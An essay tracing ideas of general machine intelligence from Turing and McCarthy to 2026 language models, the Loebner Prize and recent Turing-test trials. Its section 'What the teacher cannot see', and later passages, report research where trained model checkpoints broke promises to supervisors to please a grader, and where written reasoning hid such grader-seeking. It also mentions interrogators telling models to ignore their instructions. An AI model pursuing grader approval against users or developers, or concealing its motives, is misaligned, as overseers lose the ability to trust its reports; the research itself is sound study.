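Much of the editors' definition comes from the older aim. Turing wanted a machine whose abilities went beyond what its builders had put in, and McCarthy wanted one that could examine its own thinking and cope with problems nobody had prepared it for. But the definition drops the comparison with people that both men relied on. Its phrases "a reasonable degree" and "a variety" set no level, so two researchers could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a system met it.

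For McCarthy, AI meant human-level intelligence, and a narrow program was at best a step toward it. *Artificial general intelligence* left the word "AI" to the majority of researchers and claimed the goal of general intelligence for a separate field, distinguished by its focus on building it "in the short term". McCarthy had not promised quick results; his estimate ranged from five to 500 years.

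### Testing machines by the jobs they can do

In 2005 Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would be able to do most of the work that people do for pay. Instead of Turing's test, he proposed an *employment test*, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, which a program passes if it can perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans. Until then, the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures the field's progress. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

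A machine cannot pass the test by making small talk, and employers have every reason to judge the results strictly. But the fraction alone does not show whether the machines are general. The score is a third whether one machine can do two of those six jobs or two expert systems can do one each. Nilsson saw the danger of building thousands of special-purpose systems. He wanted a single system with a modest set of built-in abilities that people could teach to do any job, a proposal much like Turing's child machine.

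His list also includes physical jobs, such as roofer's helper, that a machine without hands could not do however well it could think. Neither Turing nor McCarthy had asked for physical work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a similar test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

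## Systems trained on text, set against the two designs, 2018 to 2026

The programs that brought general intelligence back into discussion grew out of the narrow task of predicting how a text continues. In June 2018 OpenAI published its first GPT, a neural network trained to do this on about 7,000 unpublished books. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford et al., 2018) reported that, after a little extra training, the same network could answer questions about a passage or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Nobody had written rules or axioms for either task. Developers have since made such networks thousands of times larger and added more training stages.

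### Predicting text

A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose the text is "The monkey climbed onto the box", and after the first five words the network gives "box" a probability of 1/8. The training program scores this guess as −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of error. It calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many such steps, the network might give "box" a probability of 1/4, which would lower the error to 2 bits.

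Some continuations of a text are hard to guess without real ability. In Turing's sample question, the machine had to add 34,957 and 70,764. A network that has to predict the digits after "34,957 + 70,764 =" does best if it can add.

Prediction also avoids the difficulty Turing had with rewards, which carry at most one bit each. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, learning which token comes next can supply up to log₂ 160,000, or about 17 bits, and the training program provides this information after every token. The network is given the text of "Casabianca", which Turing's child had to guess piece by piece.

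### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

After this stage, a network given a question may continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. To make it answer, people write good replies to sample requests and the developers train the network to predict those. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, used about 13,000 requests for this. They then had people rank several of the model's own replies, and trained a second network, the *reward model*, to give each reply a score *r* that fits the rankings:

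probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that people prefer A, and a three-point lead raises the chance to 95 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. People preferred replies from a model with 1.3 billion weights that had gone through these stages to replies from a model with 175 billion weights that had not.

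A reward model only imitates human opinion. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a better measure, which is whether the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple method of this kind in 2025. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If one solution in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right solution scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes every token of the right solution more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. Although nobody showed DeepSeek's model how to reason, it began to write longer workings and go back over its mistakes,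 and its score on a difficult school mathematics contest rose from about 16 per cent to over 70.

Finally, developers connect the model to a *harness*, software that carries out its requests. The model writes a request to run a program, the harness runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. A model that works towards a goal in this way is called an *agent*. Turing remarked that a machine without limbs can obey only orders "of a rather intellectual character". Searching the web and editing files fit that description, but they have effects outside the machine.

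### How close this comes to the child machine

Developers teach these systems much as Turing planned to teach his machine, but in a different order. He wanted rewards and punishments, plus a separate channel for language, which he had already described as "unemotional" in the 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. He meant to use rewards to teach the machine to obey a language. Developers teach the network language first, then use rewards mainly to improve how it uses that language.

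Turing's hope that the child program would need little built-in mechanism was also fulfilled. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a GPT network, and almost all the difference between a capable model and a useless one is in the weights. The child program was therefore far easier to write than one simulating an adult mind, as Turing's plan intended. This isn't evidence about how much mechanism human babies are born with.

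Turing's estimates of quantity were much less accurate. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is one of the larger *open-weight* models, meaning that anyone can download the weights. It has about a trillion weights of 8 bits each.

| | Turing's expectation in 1950 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 10^9 bits | 8 × 10^12 bits |
| Teaching | About as much as a human child needs | 15.5 trillion tokens |
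| Computing speed | That of 1950 is probably enough | About 3 × 10^24 operations for the training on text |

The model takes up 8,000 times the storage Turing thought sufficient for the imitation game. That is within the range he gave for the whole brain, but well above the lower values he favoured. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, also from 2025, is close to the size he proposed for the game. Its 270 million weights take up 1.08 × 10^9 bits at 4 bits each. It can follow simple instructions, but Google offers it for narrow jobs such as sorting text, and there is little reason to think it could pass as human through five minutes of questioning.

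The gap in teaching is larger. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Kimi K2 was trained on about 12 trillion, roughly 120,000 times as many. Evolution may account for part of the difference by doing some of the work before the child is born, and children also learn from sight and touch. Even so, the assumption that a machine and a child need similar amounts of teaching was wrong for every system that has worked.

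The number of operations comes from a standard approximation. For each token Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its weights, and training takes about six operations per weight:

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^24

This would take more than 90 trillion years at a thousand operations a second, roughly the pace of the Manchester computer. Turing was thinking of the speed needed to play the game, and he had no way to know how much computation the teaching would take. The amount required is probably the main reason nobody could have tried his plan properly in his lifetime or for decades afterwards.

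The other large difference is that a finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can learn from anything in its *context window*, the text it can take in at once, so a user can explain a new card game and then play it. But the weights keep no trace of what it learned once the conversation ends. Harnesses partly make up for this by letting the model save notes and read them later, which resembles the "indexes of experiences" that Turing suggested in 1951. Even with good notes, an agent lacks the unwritten habits and judgement that a person develops after six months of working somewhere.

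Developers could keep changing the weights, but new training tends to make the network worse at what it learned earlier. Psychologists described this problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, in small networks in 1989. Companies mostly deal with it by mixing old and new material, training in large batches and then releasing another version, whereas Turing's machine pupil was supposed to go on learning from whatever happened to it.

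### What the teacher cannot see

Turing expected a teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine but still be able, to some extent, to predict its behaviour. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found a case in which this prediction can fail. During training, a *grader*, usually a program, marks the model's work. A model that pursues what its developers want and one that pursues good marks behave identically wherever the grader marks as the developers would wish, so a teacher cannot tell them apart by their marks.

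Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took saved versions (checkpoints) from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a programming job that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

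| | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The trend also appeared in morally unimportant matters, such as whether to put text in double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers and left out the grader.

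Telling a model in the prompt what its grader likes would have been a worse experiment, because some models recognise the set-up. One model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. The strength of the trend varied from test to test, and the checkpoint tested had no safety training and was not the o3 that OpenAI released. The results are still good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency. A second model also became more than twice as sensitive to its grader's preferences after it was trained to cheat on tests.

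Turing called learning a search for behaviour "which will satisfy the teacher", and by that definition the late checkpoint had learned well. But Turing's teacher both set the aim and judged the results. An AI company sets the aim and leaves the judging to a program that only approximates that aim, and the model can learn where the program's scores depart from it.

### The five fields of 1948

Turing proposed five fields for a machine with almost no body, and favoured those that need little contact with the world. AI systems now have strong results in all five.

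**Games.** Chess programs had surpassed the best players long before 2018, so the harder cases were games with hidden information, such as bridge and poker. Stratego hides even more, since each side starts with 40 pieces whose identities the opponent cannot see. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025), by Sokota and colleagues, describes a program that played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. The program learned by playing against itself and can only play Stratego.

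**Learning languages.** Turing doubted that a machine could learn languages without senses and movement, but language models learned the major ones from text alone. To cover smaller languages, Meta released a system in November 2025 that transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no earlier speech recogniser had covered. It can begin to transcribe another language when given a few recordings with transcripts. Transcribing a language requires much less ability than conversing in it, and models remain far better in English than in most of the 1,600.

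**Translation.** At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, professional annotators compared systems on documents chosen to be difficult. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, was among the best for most of the language pairs they judged. Developers once had to build a separate translation system for each pair.

**Cryptography.** On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, published four papers of results that an unreleased version of its model Claude had found. The Record, a computer security news site, reported that one describes a new attack and three support the security of certain systems. The papers concern *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given point off the grid is so hard that designers base ciphers on the problem, hoping that even quantum computers will not break them. The attack is a *quasi-polynomial*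 quantum algorithm for some specially structured lattices. The number of steps it takes grows roughly like n^(log n), compared with 2^n for an exhaustive method. For n = 1,024, these are about 2^100 and 2^1,024. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards based on lattices, but the panel expected the attack to improve.

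Turing knew cryptography as the work of breaking intercepted messages, while Claude's papers are about the mathematics underneath the ciphers.

**Mathematics.** On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

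Turing chose his fields well, but his reason for favouring most of them, that they need little contact with the outside world, explains only part of machines' success in them. Proofs, decrypted messages and game results can also be checked, so developers can use them as rewards in training. Writing a good novel needs just as little contact with the world, but its quality is harder to check. Success in language and translation came from the vast supply of human writing.

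### What McCarthy asked for

McCarthy's requirements apply to these systems as much as to programs that use logic. One is that people should be able to instruct a program without knowing much about how it works.

Language models meet this requirement better than any earlier program. A user can write that the car is at the garage and the flight leaves at nine, and get a plan that includes a taxi, an option the critic Bar-Hillel had raised against the Advice Taker. McCarthy had also expected the order of declarative sentences to matter little, but it can strongly affect language models. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2024) found that shuffling the premises of simple deductions could lower accuracy by more than 30 per cent. A logic program could have proved the same conclusions from the premises in any order. The paper tested models from 2023 and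 early 2024, and later ones reason at greater length before answering.

#### Common sense and the Winograd schemas

The best-known test of common sense came from researchers in McCarthy's tradition. Hector Levesque proposed it as a replacement for Turing's test and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). Its questions come in pairs:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big. What is too big?
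- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small. What is too small?

Changing one word changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar does not reveal the answer, and the designers tried to pick questions that a web search could not answer either. At their boldest, Levesque and his colleagues suggested that a machine that answered correctly would very probably be thinking. In a 2016 contest, the best program scored 58 per cent, and no one won the $25,000 prize for reaching 90 per cent.

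Language models then solved the problem in an unexpected way. Researchers replaced "it" with each candidate and used the model to calculate which sentence was more probable, "the trophy is too big" or "the suitcase is too big". This method got 64 per cent of a standard set of 273 questions right in 2018, and 71 per cent in 2019 with GPT-2, the successor of the first GPT. That year Sakaguchi and colleagues also collected about 44,000 similar problems written by people, called *WinoGrande*. A model trained on these scored 90 per cent on the original set.

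*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2023), which Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote, accepted that programs had beaten the challenge, but not that AI had acquired reliable common sense. Programs that did well on the questions still made elementary mistakes about everyday situations elsewhere. An earlier study had also found that 37 of the 273 questions could be answered by simple association, for example because one candidate went more naturally with the key word. Choosing between two nouns also requires only a small part of what people know about everyday objects such as suitcases.

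They were right that the test settled little, although moving on to a new test every time a machine passes one is also risky. McCarthy's criterion was broader. He wanted a program to draw a wide class of immediate consequences from what it knows and is told. Current models do this on an enormous range of subjects, which no collection of axioms ever did, but they sometimes fail, and users cannot easily predict when.

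#### Learning from books

McCarthy complained in 2005 that no program could learn a branch of science from textbooks. Language models are trained on textbooks and can answer questions on most of them. But their training data includes many books on each subject, along with other writing about those books, so their answers do not show that a model can learn from a single unfamiliar book.

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) introduced a cleaner test. It uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The model gets a linguist's grammar, a word list and some translated sentences in its context window, then has to translate to and from Kalamang. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials,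 though less well in the other direction.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all the benefit of the book came from its example sentences. The grammatical explanations contributed very little, even though they stated the rules clearly. McCarthy's principle was that a program must be able to learn by being told. Learning from a grammar book looks like that, but on this evidence the models tested in 2024 were still worse at learning from explanations than from examples.

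#### New facts without rebuilding

Language models have much more *elaboration tolerance* than the programs McCarthy criticised. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, a user can simply add the sentence about the missionary who can walk on water. The remaining failures are of a different kind, in which a model can take the changed wording as input but still give the solution to the familiar puzzle. In 2024 people found that when leading models were told that a man and a goat had to cross a river in a boat with room for both, they sometimes gave answers that took the goat back and forth, as in the usual version.

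Models draw consequences less reliably from facts they learned in training. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. A model easily reverses such a fact when it is in the context window, and an agent can look the answer up. Still, the step from "A's mother is B" to "B is the mother of A" is about as immediate as a consequence can be.

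McCarthy wanted to add a sentence to a database and know what he had added, but training can change more than its author intended. In the experiment with the o3 checkpoints, Højmark and colleagues set out to instil one belief about a grader. On the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents cut the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, even the set in which the grader rewards finishing at any cost. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general.

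#### Reporting its own state

McCarthy wanted programs that could examine their own reasoning. Language models can describe theirs fluently, but the descriptions are not always true. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a version of Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimates the size of the sum, while another works out that it must end in 5. Asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

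Language models have some self-knowledge. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything. The best version detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, which is well above zero but far short of what McCarthy had in mind. Relying on a model's written reasoning also carries a practical risk. In tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, the o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in about 31 per cent of their written reasoning but acted to please them in about 40 per cent of cases, so someone reading only the reasoning would have missed some of those cases.

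### A proof by a learner, checked by logic

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the *zeta function*, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to complex numbers, is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers spread out. If the hypothesis holds, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is off by at most (√x × ln x) / 8π once *x* is past a few thousand. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The hypothesis would guarantee that the formula comes within about 1.1 million of that number, and its actual error is 38,263.

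Alpöge knew of two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar combination for the primes. Claude did more and more of the work from there. They published the result as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

Lean has a small program, its *kernel*, that accepts a step only if one of a fixed set of logical rules permits it. Claude could therefore guess as freely as it liked, since a bad guess could waste time but could not produce a false theorem. The mathematicians still had to make sure that the theorem was the right one and that nobody had smuggled in an assumption. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof a day later after four checks:

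1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the whole proof without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the steps. Two of these come with a proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one, provided set theory is sound.

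Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own tests and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compile and that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version about 220 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, which also passed.

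The division of labour is close to the Advice Taker's, in which any intelligence lay in choosing the premises, the part McCarthy never managed to program. Here a neural network that learned from text and rewards makes the choices, and the kernel makes none. McCarthy wondered whether thought is unconscious when people simply obey rules and conscious when they reason about them. In 2018 Geffner made a similar distinction between learners, which are fast and opaque like intuition, and *solvers*, which are slow but can work out an answer to any problem of the right form from an explicit description of it. He argued that general intelligence needed a tight combination of the two. He did not expect learners to get very far with problems unlike those in their experience, which now seems too pessimistic.

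The arrangement can also be used during training, because a checker that accepts only valid proofs makes an excellent grader. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, that the methods should extend to anything one can definitely test. He fears this includes making AI better at building AI. A week earlier, forecasters had expected the proof in 2035. A kernel for common sense, though, would need an agreed statement of what follows from the car being at home, and McCarthy got stuck trying to write that down.

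### Which design the record favours

The record favours Turing's design, with machines learning mainly from text, as a way to produce general ability. McCarthy wrote in 1986 that significant success in achieving generality without logic might discourage him from continuing with the logical approach. A single model that translates, programs, plans journeys and helps to prove mathematical theorems surely counts as such success, and no collection of hand-written axioms has come close to matching it.

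In the late 1990s, McCarthy described a race between his logical approach and programs that evolve intelligence as life did. He thought logic would be worth pursuing even if the "intellectually lazy" approach won, because evolution might leave people with "an intelligent but incomprehensible result". Højmark and colleagues had to invent documents and retrain copies of a model to find out whose approval it was seeking. In the Advice Taker, they could have read the sentence that stated this. That is a serious advantage, but nobody has yet been able to build the Advice Taker.

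They can also point out that text is a record of people telling one another things, so a model trained on most of it has received more advice than McCarthy ever hoped to enter by hand. This seems right but incomplete, because nobody had to translate the advice into logic first, which was the part of his plan that failed.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating human writing cannot take a machine far beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions. Such an agent would be more like the child Turing described than any current language model is. The proofs of 2026 weaken the claim that systems which begin with human text will stay near the human level, although the systems that produced them also learned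 from rewards. The proofs do not affect the argument for continual learning.

A formal proof also doesn't by itself give people the understanding McCarthy wanted. Alpöge and Claude's 17 million lines are in logic, as he would have wished, but hardly anyone can read them. Rubinstein has been writing an explanation for mathematicians, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November his draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen numbered statements that it did not prove.

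## The imitation game played with real machines, 1991 to 2026

The first public attempt at the experiment Turing had proposed for the end of the century took place on 8 November 1991, when ten judges sat at terminals in the Computer Museum in Boston. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had founded an annual prize for the most human-seeming program. He also promised $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test.

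### The Loebner Prize

The prize committee, headed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, so it made the test easier. Shieber (1994), who was one of the referees, describes the contest and its rules in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Each program and each hidden person had a single topic. The judges had to keep to that topic and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers found the judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computing.

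Six programs took part. The organisers wanted four people for comparison, but some of the rented computers failed, so only two could play. The organisers cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven so that reporters could meet their deadlines. Each judge ranked the eight players from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

On average the judges ranked the two people highest. But in eight of their 60 verdicts on programs, they mistook the program for a person. Five of those eight mistakes were about the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub. It used the methods of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum had written in the 1960s. ELIZA looks for keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions, swapping "I" and "you". When a judge wrote "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?", Weintraub's program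 asked why the judge thought "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?"

Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", which is a style rather than a subject. His program could therefore talk nonsense and still do what he had promised, unlike a program whose topic was burgundy. Shieber admired the trick and compared it to PARRY, a program from about 1972 that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, partly because real paranoid patients often ignore what someone has just said. Weizenbaum replied that, by the same reasoning, a typewriter connected to nothing would simulate a patient who never answers.

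After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program as a machine. Weintraub first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, then suggested asking the same question several times. The contest's rule against trickery forbade both.

Three judges also mistook a person, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. She had talked about Shakespeare, and at least one judge thought no human could know so much about him.

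Only two human players were left, which may have added to the judges' errors. The judges knew that at least two players were human, so any judge who mistook a person for a machine also had to label a machine as human. Robert Epstein, the organiser, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

Shieber's main complaint was that a yearly prize for an impossible task rewards tricks. He imagined such a prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1492. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest, and since a year is too short to invent the wing, his rivals build bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that flight has made little progress. Epstein had similarly concluded from the 1991 contest that AI had made little progress.

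Later contests supported Shieber's view. From 1995 the judges could talk about anything, and they had between five and 25 minutes, depending on the year. In 1997 David Levy, the chess master who had won a bet against McCarthy, won with a program called Converse. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, it had strong opinions ready about guests President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. The 2008 winner, Elbot, fooled three of twelve judges. Minsky disliked the contest so much that he offered a prize to anyone who could stop it, and Loebner joked that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. The last contest, in 2019, had no human competitors, and no program won the $100,000 prize in any year.

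### The boy from Odesa

Three programmers developed the chatbot Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It poses as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, who has a guinea pig and writes imperfect English. Judges tend to forgive a boy like that for bad grammar and for not knowing much.

On 7 June 2014, the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges had five-minute conversations with each of five chatbots while also talking to a person. A third of the judges took one of the chatbots, Eugene Goostman, for a human, and Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

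Warwick treated 30 per cent as the pass mark, though Turing had offered that figure only as a forecast. The result was weak even by that standard. Goostman would have fallen below 30 per cent if it had fooled two fewer judges, and with a sample of 30 the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 51 per cent. Weintraub's program had already fooled five judges out of ten in 1991, and in 2011 a version of another chatbot, Cleverbot, had persuaded 59 per cent of the voters at a festival in India that it was human.

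The computer scientist Scott Aaronson exposed Goostman with one plain question. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it replied that the number was between two and four, perhaps three, and then asked about his job. Turing had said that a machine could use all sorts of tricks, so the persona was not cheating, but a fair contest would have put Goostman against a real 13-year-old boy writing in a foreign language.

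### The San Diego trials

Chatbots like these reply with material their authors wrote. Language models, which compose their own replies, also failed at first. In earlier trials, interrogators who compared a person with a model directly picked out the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego ran the first controlled trials of this kind in which machines did as well as people. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 of the university's students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They released a first version of the results in March 2025.

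Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was which. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that fast replies would not reveal the machine. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages.

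Jones and Bergen compared two *prompts*, the written instructions given to a language model. In the shorter one, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules, some recent news and facts that the human players would know. The longer prompt added a persona, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

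The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Online participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

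Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators were simply guessing, which would have given every machine a score of about 50 per cent. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were paying some attention. Some of those who picked ELIZA as the human thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

The evidence for LLaMa is weaker than for GPT-4.5. Students judged it to be the human in 45 per cent of 108 games, with a margin of error of about nine points either way, so they may have been slightly better than chance at detecting it.

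GPT-4.5 raises a different difficulty, because interrogators chose it over real people 73 per cent of the time. Anyone who reversed all those verdicts would have been right equally often, so the machine was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare a witness with their own ideas of a human and of an AI. Real people fit the idea of a human to varying degrees, and a machine can fit it better than most people do. The human witnesses also had no coaching, and might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

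Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another trial with 15-minute games. In it, 205 online participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead.

| Machine | Games | Times chosen as human | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 150 | 89 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 151 | 84 | 56% |
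| ELIZA | 95 | 16 | 17% |

This comparison doesn't show whether the extra time hurt OpenAI's models, because the model changed too. LLaMa is a better comparison because the participants were similar and the persona was the same. Its score fell from 65 per cent to 56, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Interrogators who had three times as long to talk still could not reliably identify the human.

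### Set against Turing's forecast

Turing forecast that by about 2000 interrogators would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. In a game with one person and one machine, this means they would mistake the machine for the person at least 30 per cent of the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were mistaken for the person 36 and 38 per cent of the time, though both fell just below 30 per cent among the students alone. With the persona, both were well above 30 per cent in both groups.

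The forecast therefore came true about 25 years late, on machines far larger than the one Turing had in mind. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which at 16 bits each take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, some 6,500 times the storage he had allowed.

To be indistinguishable from a person, a machine has to score about 50 per cent, a much stricter standard than Turing's forecast. Only the models with the persona met it consistently. Turing's other standard was how often interrogators go wrong when a man pretends to be a woman. Jones and Bergen ran no such games, but 50 per cent is probably at least as strict, since the man would be unlikely to beat a real woman more than half the time.

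These tests don't settle Turing's 1952 prediction that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to stand a chance with no questions barred. The interrogators in San Diego could ask anything, but they had little time and no particular skill.

### What the interrogators asked

Turing's sample questions were about a sonnet, a sum and a chess position. The San Diego interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games, asking about a witness's day or job. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19 per cent they asked whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

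Interrogators did best when they wrote something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Thirty-four years earlier, Weintraub had named gibberish as the way to expose his own program. Few interrogators tried these methods, though, and those who did may just have been better players.

Questions about the weather and human experiences worked worst. A model has been trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on your face, so it can produce another.

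Interrogators most often cited a witness's writing style to explain their verdicts. Their verdicts were more accurate when they considered how directly the witness handled questions or noticed a gap in its knowledge. One interrogator judged a witness human because it did not know something "that any AI should know". A judge in 1991 had mistaken Cynthia Clay for a machine because she knew too much, but in 2025 the same reasoning was usually sound.

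Students did better than online participants whichever kind of question they asked, perhaps because they could test one another on campus life. Experience with chatbots did not help, and neither did knowledge of how language models work, at least at the level these participants had.

### A bet that ends in 2029

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a far longer version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. The bet is still undecided, and the $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

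Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Three judges each spend two hours talking by text with every one of four candidates, a computer and three people, which adds up to 24 hours of conversation. The computer has to satisfy two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

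Three judges are few, so luck could matter. If a machine had one chance in three of fooling each judge independently, it would meet the first condition about a quarter of the time:

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27 ≈ 0.26

The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, and each session has at least three such trials.

The Daily Dot pointed out at the time that Goostman's five-minute conversations did not come close to meeting these terms. Kurzweil did not try to claim the money. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed the test.

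Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, argued that a machine could not learn enough from books, because people never write down most of what they know about having a body, perceiving and feeling. He thought a smart judge could expose the machine just by asking about such things. Kurzweil expected engineers to work out the brain's methods from detailed scans and then let a machine educate itself by reading.

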